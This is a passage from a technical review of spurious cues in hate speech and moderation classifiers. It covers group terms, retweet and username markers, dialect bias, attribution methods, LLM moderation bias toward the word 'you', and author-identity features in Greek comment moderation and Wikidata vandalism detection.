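The false positive rate may also be lower partly because the masked classifier flags fewer posts of every kind. If X absorbs the association between group terms and hate, hateful posts about those groups lose that association too, and the classifier may miss more of them. The drop in macro F1 on Stormfront, where much of the hate concerns race, is consistent with this, but the paper gives no recall figures. The classifier still flagged some posts, since one that flagged none would have a macro F1 of about 47% on Stormfront.

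### A later test on nine datasets

In *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023) compared removal and masking again, using BERT classifiers trained on nine hate speech datasets together. They also tried their own method, which adds training sentences written by the language model GPT-3. Many of these are harmless sentences containing group terms, much like the Wikipedia passages that Dixon and colleagues added. They also tested the classifiers on a "challenge set" from outside the nine datasets.

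| Treatment | Macro F1, nine datasets | F1, challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.95% | 82.53% |
| Masking | 84.58% | 81.87% |
| Removal | 85.33% | 79.01% |
| Added sentences | 86.41% | 88.49% |

Removal did slightly better than masking on the nine datasets, and both did worse than no treatment on the challenge set. These results cast doubt on masking as a general way to make classifiers more robust, but they do not contradict the main finding of Ramponi and Tonelli, who had also found that masking group terms usually lowered F1. They argued for masking because it lowered the false positive rate, which Zhang and colleagues did not report.

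Adding sentences to the training data greatly improved the classifier's performance on the challenge set. However, GPT-3 wrote both those sentences and the harmless half of the challenge set, so the improvement may come partly from the classifier recognising GPT-3's style.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for suspicious patterns longer than a single token. Of the 180 they examined, 7.2% consisted of a hashtag before an insulting word and 2.8% of text in capitals. They compared how much each pattern changed the prediction of a classifier trained on one dataset with the average change across classifiers trained on the different datasets. For most patterns the difference was below 0.2 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, which they considered minimal. A difference of that size could still change the classification of a borderline post, but the result supports the earlier point that a strong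 association in the data doesn't prove that a classifier relies on it.

### What the experiments leave open about formatting

Ramponi and Tonelli give "RT" as an example of a spurious token that isn't a group term, but "rt" is missing from their appendix, which lists every token they removed and masked. "[user]" and "[url]" are also missing.

The averaging explains why "rt" is missing. The 200 tokens chosen for annotation all scored at least 0.33, and a token that scores above zero on only one of four platforms can't average more than 0.25, so even the strongest marker peculiar to Twitter would not have been chosen. "[user]" may have scored above zero on other platforms, since people mention usernames there too. It could therefore have reached the annotators and been left out of the appendix, which includes only tokens they agreed on.

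Few of the 82 other spurious tokens look like formatting residue. Thirty-three of them are word fragments, such as the endings "s" and "ing", and most of the rest are ordinary words like "country", "kids" and "society". The mixed results for this group therefore don't show that cleaning up platform markers is useless.

The choice of measure is another limitation. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless retweet because of "rt", the false positive rate counts the error only when the tweet also contains a group term. Macro F1 covers all posts, but it doesn't show which token caused an error.

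Testing a classifier on another platform does not reveal every effect of a marker such as "rt". Stormfront has no retweets, so "rt" would rarely cause a false alarm there. A classifier that relies on "rt" as a sign of hate might instead miss hateful Stormfront posts because they lack it. The false alarms would occur on Twitter, where the marker can also raise the test score because it has the same association with hate in the training and test tweets.

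Ramponi and Tonelli list "RT [user]: I'm mad at this" among the posts that BERT wrongly flagged. The retweet marker may have caused the error, but "mad" is also one of the 82 spurious tokens. Classifying the tweet with and without its first two tokens would help show whether the marker was responsible. A larger test could add "rt [user]:" to thousands of harmless tweets and count how many classifications change, then retrain the classifier without those tokens.

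### Placeholders for usernames

Researchers usually replace usernames to protect people's privacy, which also stops a classifier from learning individual names. For *Predictive Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection on Twitter*, Kshirsagar, Cukuvac and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on tweets collected by Waseem and Hovy. They suspected it had learned individual usernames when it flagged a harmless retweet containing two of them.

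Kshirsagar and colleagues also measured how replacing names with placeholders affected validation loss, which penalises a classifier for assigning low probabilities to the correct labels. The average loss across several datasets was 0.32 with the original names and 0.46 with placeholders, so they kept the names. The lower loss may come from memorising usernames rather than understanding language, because their method did not keep people whose posts were in the training data out of the validation data. The software also replaced other names, such as those of people and places, and in the published example it mistook "RT" for a name, so the difference of 0.14 is not due to usernames alone.

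A placeholder hides who is being mentioned, but it can strengthen the cue that someone is. In the invented set of 1,000 tweets, suppose that 60 usernames each occur in five tweets, one of them hateful, and that no tweet mentions more than one user. Each name has a PMI of 1 and a weighted PMI of 1, too low to stand out among thousands of tokens. If one placeholder replaces them all, it occurs in 300 tweets, 60 of them hateful. Its PMI is still 1, but its weighted PMI is 60, the same as that of "rt". (Some tokenisers already treat the @ sign as a separate token, in which case a similar cue existed before the replacement.)

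The success of masking group terms, which also replaces many words with one token, doesn't contradict this, because Ramponi and Tonelli masked those terms only in the data used to develop the classifier. Whatever it learned about the placeholder had no effect on the test posts. But they also put "[user]" into the test posts, where any association the classifier has learned with it can affect the verdict.

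That association varies between datasets. *Frisio41 at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Guler, Laignelet and Frisiani, 2019) describes an entry in a competition on offensive tweets, whose organisers had replaced every username with "@USER". Harmless tweets contained an average of 2.75 placeholders and offensive ones 2.03, the opposite of what the Twitter ranking by Ramponi and Tonelli might suggest. The two results are not strictly comparable, because offensive language is a broader category than hate speech, and because an average count depends heavily on long reply chains, while PMI depends only on whether the token is present. Still, a classifier that learned to associate mentions with offence in one dataset could make errors on another.

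Guler and colleagues reduced repeated placeholders to a single one because they thought the repeats had too much influence on the classifier. They then added the original count as a separate feature, but this brought no improvement. The classes differed by less than 0.12 standard deviations in this count, so it was little help in classifying any individual tweet.

Deleting the placeholders avoids the problem more thoroughly. *Bidirectional Recurrent Models for Offensive Tweet Classification* (2019), another entry in the competition, does this, but also shows what is lost when a real username is removed. In "Hey @LIRR, you are disgusting", the name belongs to the Long Island Rail Road, so the target is an organisation rather than a person, a distinction the competition asked participants to make. The loss is smaller for a classifier that only has to recognise hostile language.

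A compromise is to keep the names of well-known accounts. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) replaces usernames with "@user" unless they appear more than 100 times in the dataset, a rule meant to preserve public figures and prominent accounts. This retains useful context but also keeps the names that a classifier has the most opportunities to learn. If people often attack a certain politician, the classifier may treat any mention of that politician as a sign of disruptive behaviour. Before keeping a frequent name, a team could check how evenly it is spread across the classes.

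### The artifacts statement

Ramponi and Tonelli propose that dataset creators publish an "artifacts statement", a short list of the tokens most strongly associated with each class of interest. It would supplement the data statement, an existing form of documentation that describes who created a dataset, how they did it and what biases it may have. The proposed template has three parts:

- At least ten of the most informative tokens for each class of interest, with their scores if possible.
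- The definition of each class, because "hateful" can mean different things in different datasets.
- The method used to score the tokens, together with any cleaning and removal of duplicates.

The example for the Reddit data includes "gay" with a score of 0.79 and "women" with 0.76, where the highest-ranked token scores 1. Anyone planning to use the data would see from these scores that harmless posts about gay people or women need a separate test.

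The statement uses token rankings from a single dataset, not averages across platforms, so it is well suited to finding leftover formatting. A statement for the Twitter data would have listed "rt" and "[user]" among its first five tokens. A similar list for Ruster's oldest deletion discussions might have alerted him to "utc" before he trained a classifier.

A list of tokens does not show how many people used each one. It would have shown "football" in Waseem and Hovy's dataset of tweets, but not whether the word came from hundreds of users or mainly from one. Adding the number of users for each token would help, and would not require naming them.

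*Variationist* (Ramponi, Casula and Menini, 2024) describes a tool that could support such checks by measuring the association between tokens and almost any other information about a text, such as its date or its author's characteristics. In one case study, the word "gay" was more indicative of a "hateful" label when the annotator was straight than when the annotator was bisexual, gay or of another orientation. Group terms can therefore become cues through who labels the posts as well as how the posts are selected.

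In another case study, on regional language in Italy, Ramponi and colleagues excluded the "user" and "url" placeholders from the analysis. This is sensible for studying dialects, but in an artifacts statement it would hide tokens that the classifier can still use.

In *[MASK]ED*, Niaouri, Ghilene and colleagues (2025) used PMI scores calculated for 13 datasets to choose which tokens to hide while preparing a language model for classification. The model had to guess the hidden tokens from their context, so it learned more about those with high scores, whereas Ramponi and Tonelli had used masking to reduce the influence of such tokens. The method improved results on ten datasets. But it would also make the model focus on a token like "rt" if that token had a high score, so the list of tokens needs checking first.

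### Group terms in newer systems

Tests show that group terms still affect the verdicts of commercial moderation services and language models. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) examined services from companies including Amazon and Microsoft, and estimated how much each word contributed to a verdict. The services relied too heavily on group terms, so they flagged harmless posts. They also had trouble with hate speech that contained no group terms or used disguised spellings.

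*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found many false positives among posts that language models wrote about gay people. Perspective, Jigsaw's service for scoring comments, correctly identified 87 of these posts as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508 others, a precision of about 15%. One harmless post that the detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome".

Such counts alone do not prove that the group term caused the errors, because posts about different groups can also differ in their other words. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) avoids this problem by changing only the group term in each sentence. This change reversed at least one verdict in 10.5% of hateful sentence templates for the language model Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. All four models agreed well with the correct labels overall.

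Hy4 missed hate speech against women at a rate 8.3 percentage points higher than in otherwise identical sentences about other groups. For DeepSeek, the difference was 4.4 points. A measure based only on harmless posts, such as the false positive rate Ramponi and Tonelli used, would not have detected this.

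## The Davidson tweets and later language models: punctuation and the @ sign

Ramponi and Tonelli's token rankings describe datasets, so they don't depend on which classifier is trained on the posts. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, instead started from a trained BERT classifier and looked for the tokens behind its mistakes. One of their experiments used about 25,000 tweets from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017). The top tokens included slurs, the @ sign and the exclamation mark.

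### Attribution instead of weights

In a linear classifier, "utc" has one weight, which applies to every post. BERT has no single weight for each token. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and recalculates that list in each layer using information from the rest of the post. The word "sick" therefore affects the result differently in "that's sick" and "you make me sick". Researchers can only estimate how much a token contributed to a particular classification, using techniques called attribution methods.

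Feature attribution scores each token in a single post. LIME does this by deleting words, whereas Pezeshkpour and colleagues used gradients, which measure how much the classifier's output would change if the numbers in a token's embedding changed slightly. Averaging over the embedding gives one score per token. Plain gradients can mislead when the output has levelled off, because one insult among five may then seem to make no difference. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over many steps between an empty input and the real post.

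Instance attribution scores the training posts. It estimates how the verdict on a new post would change if a certain training post counted slightly more. Retraining the classifier for each training post would take far too long, so researchers use an approximation known as an influence function:

influence of training post i on new post t ≈ gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gₜ is the gradient of the classifier's error on the new post with respect to the classifier's parameters, and gᵢ is the same for the training post. H is a matrix that describes how the total training error curves as the parameters change. The influence is large and positive if adjusting the parameters to fit the training post would also improve the fit to the new one. Even this takes a lot of computation for a model of BERT's size, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues applied it only to the last layer. They also tried a method that needs less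 computation, which picks the training posts whose internal representations are closest to that of the new post.

Feature attribution can highlight only tokens in the post it explains. Instance attribution returns entire training posts, and people then have to work out what made them influential.

### Joining the two methods

Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined the two by looking for influential tokens within influential training posts. They illustrate this with a classifier that wrongly flags the tweet "yo! that's sick". One of the most influential training tweets might be "shut up!", and highlighting its exclamation mark shows what the two tweets have in common. One version of the method finds such tokens by calculating a second gradient, which measures how the training post's influence would change with each token's embedding.

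The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of validation posts, preferably ones that the classifier finds difficult.
2. For each of these, rank the training posts by influence and keep those at both ends of the ranking, such as the top and bottom 10%.
3. In each training post kept, find the token that contributes most to its influence.
4. Count these tokens over the whole validation set. Those that appear unusually often are suspects.
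5. Change the suspect tokens in the validation posts and check whether the predictions change.

The researchers first tried this on film reviews that contained a rating such as "8/10". Replacing the ratings with contradictory ones flipped up to 38% of a classifier's predictions, which showed that it relied on them. Integrated gradients placed a rating among the top five tokens for 78% of the reviews. Versions of the joint method did so for 48% to 99%, depending on which techniques they combined. Influential training reviews without highlighted tokens did not help identify the ratings.

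In a small trial, nine experienced graduate students then searched for misleading words that the researchers had planted in the reviews. They found 3.7% of the planted words using influential training reviews alone, 31.6% using integrated gradients and 47.0% using the joint method.

### The leading tokens for misclassified tweets

Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms. They downloaded the posting histories of the 33,458 users whose tweets matched and drew a random sample of tweets containing listed terms. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The majority of workers chose "offensive" for 76% of the tweets and "hate speech" for 5%.

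Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 of the tweets, and it reached 91.1% accuracy. They noticed nothing odd when they read the training tweets that most influenced its mistakes. They then ranked the tokens, excluding slurs and other words from a hate speech lexicon because those are legitimate evidence. For misclassified tweets, the top tokens were ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&" under integrated gradients, and "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is" under the joint method.

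To check these results, the researchers replaced each token with the placeholder that BERT uses for a hidden word and classified the tweets again. They left the classifier unchanged, whereas Ramponi and Tonelli had masked tokens before training.

| Masked token | Method that listed it | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| "white" | Joint method | 33.3% |
| "you" | Both | 13.6% |
| "the" | Integrated gradients | 12.7% |
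| "is" | Joint method | 12.5% |
| "." | Integrated gradients | 12.1% |
| ":" | Integrated gradients | 11.1% |
| "@" | Both | 10.5% |
| "!" | Joint method | 7.6% |
| "&" | Integrated gradients | 7.1% |
| "trash" | Joint method | 5.0% |
| A random token | Neither | 1.8% |

Masking gives stronger evidence than a ranking. A token can rank high simply because it is common, and a gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change that never occurs in a real tweet. Masking changes the tweet itself, so if the classification flips, that proves the token affected it. The figure for random tokens shows that most tokens have little effect on their own.

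The comparison with random tokens may still overstate how much particular tokens matter, because a tweet can contain several "@" signs or full stops, and masking all of them changes more than masking one random token. The paper also doesn't report how many tweets contained each token, so the 33.3% for "white" could come from a handful of tweets. If the researchers masked tokens only in misclassified tweets, many of those were probably borderline cases whose classification almost any edit could change.

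The flip rates also don't show which way the predictions changed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on these tokens to predict toxicity, but masking "@" could have made some tweets look more offensive rather than less.

Some of the punctuation is probably left over from Twitter's formatting. Retweet markers, which put a colon after the username, would explain "@" and ":". Twitter's data feed also wrote an ampersand as "&amp;amp;", so an "&" may be part of that code. But the @ sign can also mark the target of an attack, and Davidson and colleagues deliberately gave their classifier the number of mentions, retweets and links in each tweet.

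### Dialect in the same tweets

Pezeshkpour and colleagues were looking for the source of a bias that Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) had reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Sap and colleagues estimated how likely each of the Davidson tweets was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. They used a model of word use trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data. The estimated probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 and with "neither" at −0.41.

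A neural classifier trained on the tweets learned the same association. Among tweets that the crowd workers had considered harmless, it labelled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. Vocabulary is part of the reason. Jigsaw's Perspective service gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing to speakers of the dialect.

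Dialect resembles an author cue because it comes from the writer rather than the message. But an author-disjoint split would not expose a classifier that relies on dialect or on a group term. Cleaning the text would not help much either, since the bias is partly in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Without further information, workers said a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of cases. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect and to 30.1% when they mentioned the author's likely race. If a classifier learns the errors in the original labels, repeating them also raises its test score.

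The two studies are consistent, but neither shows that punctuation explains the dialect bias. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not check whether their tokens were more common in one dialect. "Is" would be worth checking because speakers of African American English can leave it out, as in "he late", so its presence could indicate that a tweet is in a different dialect.

### Limits of attribution

The two rankings share only "you" and "@", although they cover the same classifier and tweets. On average, the joint method's tokens flipped 13.8% of predictions and the integrated gradients tokens flipped 11.2%, but without "white" the joint method's average drops to 9.8%. Performance also varies by task. The version of the joint method used for the tweets found the ratings in 98% of film reviews, but on a task about pairs of sentences it detected a known misleading pattern in 37.9% of cases, compared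 with 16.7% for random choice. The version that did best on the sentence pairs, with 80.9%, found only 53% of the ratings.

Masking one token at a time can miss tokens that matter together. If a tweet contains two insults and either alone would get it flagged, masking one changes nothing, so both seem unimportant. Masking can also make a single word seem important when the whole phrase is what matters. "White trash" is an insult as a phrase, but a method that scores single tokens splits it into a group term and a word for rubbish. "White" may have had such a high flip rate because masking it breaks up the phrase.

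Ravuru and Srivastava found such dependence in the CivilComments data. Their program found ten suspicious patterns, including interjections and frequent use of "you". For all ten, edits that removed several patterns at once changed both classifiers' predictions. When the program removed each pattern while trying to preserve the others, one of the ten no longer passed the test for BERT.

One of the ten patterns was derogatory language, which is a good reason to call a comment toxic. Tests of this kind can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but not whether it should. Punctuation can also be a valid clue, since "shut up!" is a little harsher than "shut up". To decide whether a classifier gives the exclamation mark too much weight, researchers would have to ask both the classifier and human readers to judge comments with and without it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not do this, but a study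 of newer models has made a similar comparison for the word "you".

### Language models and the word "you"

Large language models are replacing classifiers trained for a single task. Yue and Vance (2026) report in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that Perspective stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and is due to close at the end of the year. A website can now describe its rules in ordinary language and ask a model whether a post breaks them. The model may never have trained on the site's labelled posts, so it has less opportunity to learn that "utc" is associated with constructive editors there. It can still bring associations from its earlier training.

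Yue and Vance compared the labels that seven language models and crowd workers gave to comments from news websites. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 1.25 million comments. The table shows how often it flagged comments that most crowd workers considered harmless, along with the rate for a single crowd worker.

| Harmless comments | Flagged by Haiku | Flagged by one crowd worker |
|---|---|---|
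| No "you" | 12% | 6% |
| Four or more uses of "you" | 51% | 10% |

Haiku flagged more comments of every kind, but the word "you" affected its labels much more than the crowd worker's. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". When the researchers set all seven models to flag only as many comments as the crowd did, each still flagged harmless comments with four or more uses of "you" at least 3.3 times as often as those with none.

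The bias can distort research on online discussions. People deep in a thread use "you" more often because they are answering someone. The share of comments that Haiku labelled toxic rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the share that the crowd labelled toxic fell by 0.12 points. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered made the distortion worse.

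Changing "you" to "they" also changes the meaning, because insulting someone directly is different from gossiping about them. The result is still convincing, because people who read the same comments reacted much less to the word. Overall agreement with the human labels would not have revealed the problem. In one comparison, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did, but only Haiku's verdicts produced a false rise.

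However, whether a word like "you" makes a model more or less likely to flag a sentence can depend on what the model is meant to detect. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested models on hate speech rather than toxicity, and Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you", apparently because it treated the sentence as an attack on one person.

Offensive vocabulary explains only some of the false alarms. According to *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), language models flag harmless comments more often when the comments contain offensive terms, but they also flag many that contain none. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues found that safety classifiers can rely on stock phrases when judging whether a text is harmful.

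### Layout, usernames and author details

There is much less evidence about formatting residue. There seems to be no published study that adds a signature, timestamp or retweet marker to real posts and counts how often a language model's moderation verdict changes. Tools for such a test exist, however. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that automatically alters text while preserving its meaning, for example by doubling spaces, breaking lines mid-sentence or removing Markdown formatting.

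The closest evidence concerns the layout around a post. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave 3,000 of the Davidson tweets to seven language models under 12 versions of the task. Showing the tweets in batches of six instead of one at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The share labelled hate speech rose in three models and fell in four. Across all models and versions, the share of the same tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

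Repeating a version with the same model gave nearly identical labels, so random variation cannot explain these differences. The wording of the instructions also matters. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), accuracy on hate speech was about five points higher when the policy was written in a style meant for human annotators. Larger models were less sensitive to such changes. These results don't show how a model reacts to markup inside a post, but they make it risky to assume that layout has no effect.

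Experiments with author details mostly concern tasks other than moderation. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 assessments of statements on social, political and health topics. Assessments from four models agreed closely when the models were given only the text, but less closely when the researchers attributed the same statement to another model or to a person of a certain nationality. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), DeepSeek refused requests for jokes about able-bodied people 30 percentage points less often when the request described the speaker as blind. For Grok, the difference was about one point.

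Swapping names is difficult because the text may contradict the new name. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) gave language models posts by three Spanish party leaders under each other's names. In many of his posts, Prime Minister Sánchez speaks for the government, as in "vamos a destinar" ("we are going to allocate") followed by a sum in millions of euros. Such a post makes little sense under an opposition leader's name, and removing the name would not hide who wrote it.

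Dialect has received more attention. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's possible answers during training. Their scores agreed with human preferences about four percentage points less often on texts in African American Language (another name for the dialect Sap and colleagues studied) than on matching texts in mainstream white English.

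In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight moderation systems and language models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. All eight did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The study used older language models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current ones may do better.

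The author's identity can legitimately matter in such cases. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that members of targeted groups often based their decision to report a slur on whether they assumed the author belonged to the group, more so for some slurs than others. Perspective gave a post the same score either way.

### Newer ways to inspect a model

Instead of calculating attributions, researchers can ask a language model for the reason behind its verdict. The answer is more text from the same model and not a record of how it reached the verdict, but it can reveal inconsistent standards. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports 30 hateful sentence templates that Hy4 missed when they were about women. For 22 of these, its stated reasons differed by group, for example treating a sentence about women as personal dislike but the identical sentence about another group as an attack on that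 group. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex did not close the gap.

Sparse autoencoders examine the model's internal calculations. Single units in a neural network often seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. As *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a sparse autoencoder converts the network's internal numbers for a token, x, into a longer list of features, h, most of which are zero. It then tries to reconstruct x from h. Training minimises

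‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as insults or perhaps usernames.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this to a classifier of news articles. Its autoencoder turns 768 numbers per token into 6,144 features, of which at most eight can be active at once. The program ranks the features by how the classifier performs on texts that activate them, so a researcher can start with the features linked to errors.

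*Qwen-Scope* (2026) builds a toxicity classifier directly from such features. It selects features that are active much more often in toxic examples than in harmless ones, and anyone can trace a classification to a feature and a token. This makes a spurious cue easier to find but doesn't stop the classifier from using it. If toxic training posts contained more usernames, the method could select a feature for the @ sign too.

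Researchers can also set a model's features to zero, much as Pezeshkpour and colleagues masked tokens. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses on examples in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women. The researchers zero the features that best indicate gender, retrain the classifier and test it on balanced data. The same experiment with features for usernames or timestamps would show how much a moderation model depends on them, but nobody appears to have published one.

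## When the author's identity is used on purpose: Greek news comments and vandalism detection

The classifiers in the earlier cases picked up author cues by accident. Some developers supply the author's identity deliberately, because a person who has often broken a site's rules is more likely to break them again. This can make a classifier more accurate, but it can also classify the same words differently depending on who posted them.

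### A vector for each commenter

Gazzetta is a Greek sports news site whose moderators accept or reject readers' comments. In *Improved Abusive Comment Moderation with User Embeddings*, Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on about 1.45 million of these comments, of which the moderators had rejected 34%. They tested it on comments from the following five weeks.

The text-only version is a recurrent neural network, which reads a comment word by word and updates a list of 128 numbers after each word. The final list, h, determines the probability of rejection:

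P(reject) = σ(Wh + b)

W contains learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A second version adds a term for the author:

P(reject) = σ(Wh + W′v + b)

Here v is the author's user embedding, a list of 300 numbers. It starts out random, and training adjusts it together with the other weights. Simpler versions replace v with a single number per user, or group users into types. Users with more than ten training comments were "green" if at most 33% of those comments were rejected, "red" if at least 66% were, and "yellow" if the share was in between.

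| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text and a vector per user | 0.807 |
| Text and one number per user | 0.805 |
| Text and a vector per user type | 0.804 |
| Text and one number per user type | 0.803 |
| Text only | 0.792 |
| User's past rejection rate only | 0.686 |
| User type only | 0.638 |

W′v is a single number that shifts the score of everything a user writes by the same amount before σ is applied. The small advantage of the vectors must therefore come from how training proceeds, although Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that the vectors capture more about a user than a single number can.

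A user's rejection rate predicts the moderators' decisions fairly well without the comment's text, yet adding user identity to the text raised the AUC by only 1.5 points. The gain may be small because people with bad records write comments that the classifier can already identify from their wording. The text-only classifier may also have learned to recognise regular commenters by their style, which a test on users absent from the training data could have revealed.

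Identity helped most with ambiguous comments. The moderators had rejected "Ooooh, down to Pireaus..." because it begins an abusive slogan. The text-only classifier gave it a rejection probability of 0.34, and the version with user vectors gave it 0.72 because its author had a very high rejection rate. For a remark about "the filth of Greek soccer", user vectors lowered the probability from 0.57 to 0.15 because its author had a very low rejection rate. They would also raise the probability for a harmless comment by someone with a high rejection rate, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

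### Commenters with little history

Nearly three quarters of the roughly 30,000 people in the training data wrote ten comments or fewer. The classifier gives all of them, and anyone new, the same "unknown" vector. These people wrote 7% of the training comments and 13% of the test comments.

The version with one number per user type learned −0.47 for green users, 0.20 for yellow, 0.26 for unknown and 1.15 for red, where a higher number makes rejection more likely. A comment with a 30% probability of rejection from a green user would have a 47% probability from an unknown user and 68% from a red one. A newcomer, who counts as unknown, is treated slightly worse than a yellow user, who has had about half their comments rejected. This may be accurate on average, if occasional commenters break the rules more often than their wording suggests, but it penalises newcomers for other people's behaviour.

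A user vector changes only when someone retrains the classifier, so a person who starts behaving better keeps their old vector until then. Types are easier to update, but they depend on a rejection rate that counts all past comments equally. Someone with 70 rejections in 100 comments would need seven accepted comments in a row to stop being red, and 113 in total to become green.

### Recent tweets as a profile

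A classifier can also use what the author has written elsewhere. *You Are What You Tweet* tested this with up to 20 of each author's latest tweets. The program averaged the word vectors in these tweets and added the result to the representation of the tweet being classified. The paper tested the corrected version of Badjatiya's classifier on the datasets of Waseem and Hovy and of Davidson and colleagues, and on the set that Arango and colleagues had built from both.

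| Dataset | Macro F1, random split: without → with history | Macro F1, author-disjoint split: without → with history |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.3% → 87.6% | 61.1% → 63.6% |
| Davidson | 69.9% → 70.0% | 68.8% → 68.6% |
| Combined | 82.0% → 84.6% | 75.7% → 76.1% |

The gain from adding author history on Waseem and Hovy's tweets shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.5 when the test authors are absent from the training data, as one would expect if the history partly served to identify the author. All tweets by the same person come with the same 20-tweet average, so a classifier trained on some of them can use that average to identify the person's other tweets in the test. The smaller gain is better evidence that past tweets help to interpret a new one. Even 2.5 points may be too high, because the program used each author's latest tweets at the time of collection, and these could be later than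 the tweet being classified.

Using an author's history can also make classification worse when little of it is available. On the random split of Waseem and Hovy's data, it lowered macro F1 from 75.8% to 68.0% for authors with at most five available tweets, although there were only 58 tweets from these authors to classify.

Profile details are weaker evidence than past posts. *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection* (Fehn Unsvåg and Gambäck, 2018) compared users in English, Portuguese and German datasets and found no characteristic that clearly separated those who had posted hate speech from those who had not. In the English data, 60% of users who had posted hate speech had customised their profile page, compared with 72% of the others. In the Portuguese data the pattern was reversed, with 75% and 67%. A classifier that learned this cue from one dataset would apply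 it wrongly in the other. Adding user features to the text improved classification slightly, and network features, such as follower count, helped most consistently.

### Harmless edits by unregistered users on Wikidata

Wikidata is Wikimedia's free database of facts, which anyone can edit. Programs give each edit a vandalism score, and reviewers check the most suspicious edits first. *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata* (Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) examines whether these programs treat unregistered users fairly. Vandalism differs from disruptive posting, but the programs rely on author cues that a moderation system could also use, such as whether the author is registered and how old the account is.

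Their main measure considers only harmless edits:

bias ratio = average score for unregistered users ÷ average score for registered users

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The ratio was 310.7 for the Wikidata Vandalism Detector (WDVD), the most accurate program at the time. When an unregistered user and a registered user each added the same place of death for the politician Guido Westerwelle, the unregistered user's edit got a vandalism score about 900 times higher.

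One defence of such scores is that they reflect real differences. In the data used to develop the detectors, 9% of edits by unregistered users counted as vandalism, compared with 0.03% of those by registered users. A program that used only registration status would therefore have a ratio of about 300, close to WDVD's.

But those labels came from reviewers who could see who had made each edit. Heindorf and colleagues used a sample of 2,000 edits that an annotator had judged without knowing the editors' registration status. Of the 1,103 edits the annotator judged harmless, reviewers had undone 103 of the 126 by unregistered users and 42 of the 977 by registered users. Half the sample was undone edits, so these shares are far higher than in daily practice. The odds of a harmless edit being undone were about 100 times higher for unregistered users, and this ratio doesn't depend on the proportion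 of undone edits in the sample.

A second blind check, of 1,000 edits from the test period, weakens the defence further. Under the original labels, 16.7% of unregistered users' edits and 0.07% of registered users' edits in that period were vandalism, a ratio of about 250. Weighting the blind judgements by the size of each group gives about 36% and 4.5%, a ratio of eight. The figure for registered users is uncertain because it depends largely on 11 edits that reviewers had left in place. Unregistered users still seem to vandalise more often, but by a much smaller factor than under the original labels. With the blind labels, WDVD's bias ratio for harmless edits fell to 143.4, still very high.

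### What the remedies cost

Heindorf and colleagues tried four kinds of remedy. The table gives the AUC and the PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. PR-AUC depends heavily on how many of the highest-scoring edits are vandalism. Only 0.4% of the test edits were labelled as vandalism, so a random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.004.

| Detector | PR-AUC | AUC | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
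| WDVD | 0.547 | 0.990 | 310.7 |
| ORES, Wikimedia's own system | 0.434 | 0.965 | 133.1 |
| WDVD with unregistered users' scores lowered | 0.340 | 0.976 | 11.8 |
| FAIR-S, no features about the user | 0.316 | 0.963 | 11.9 |
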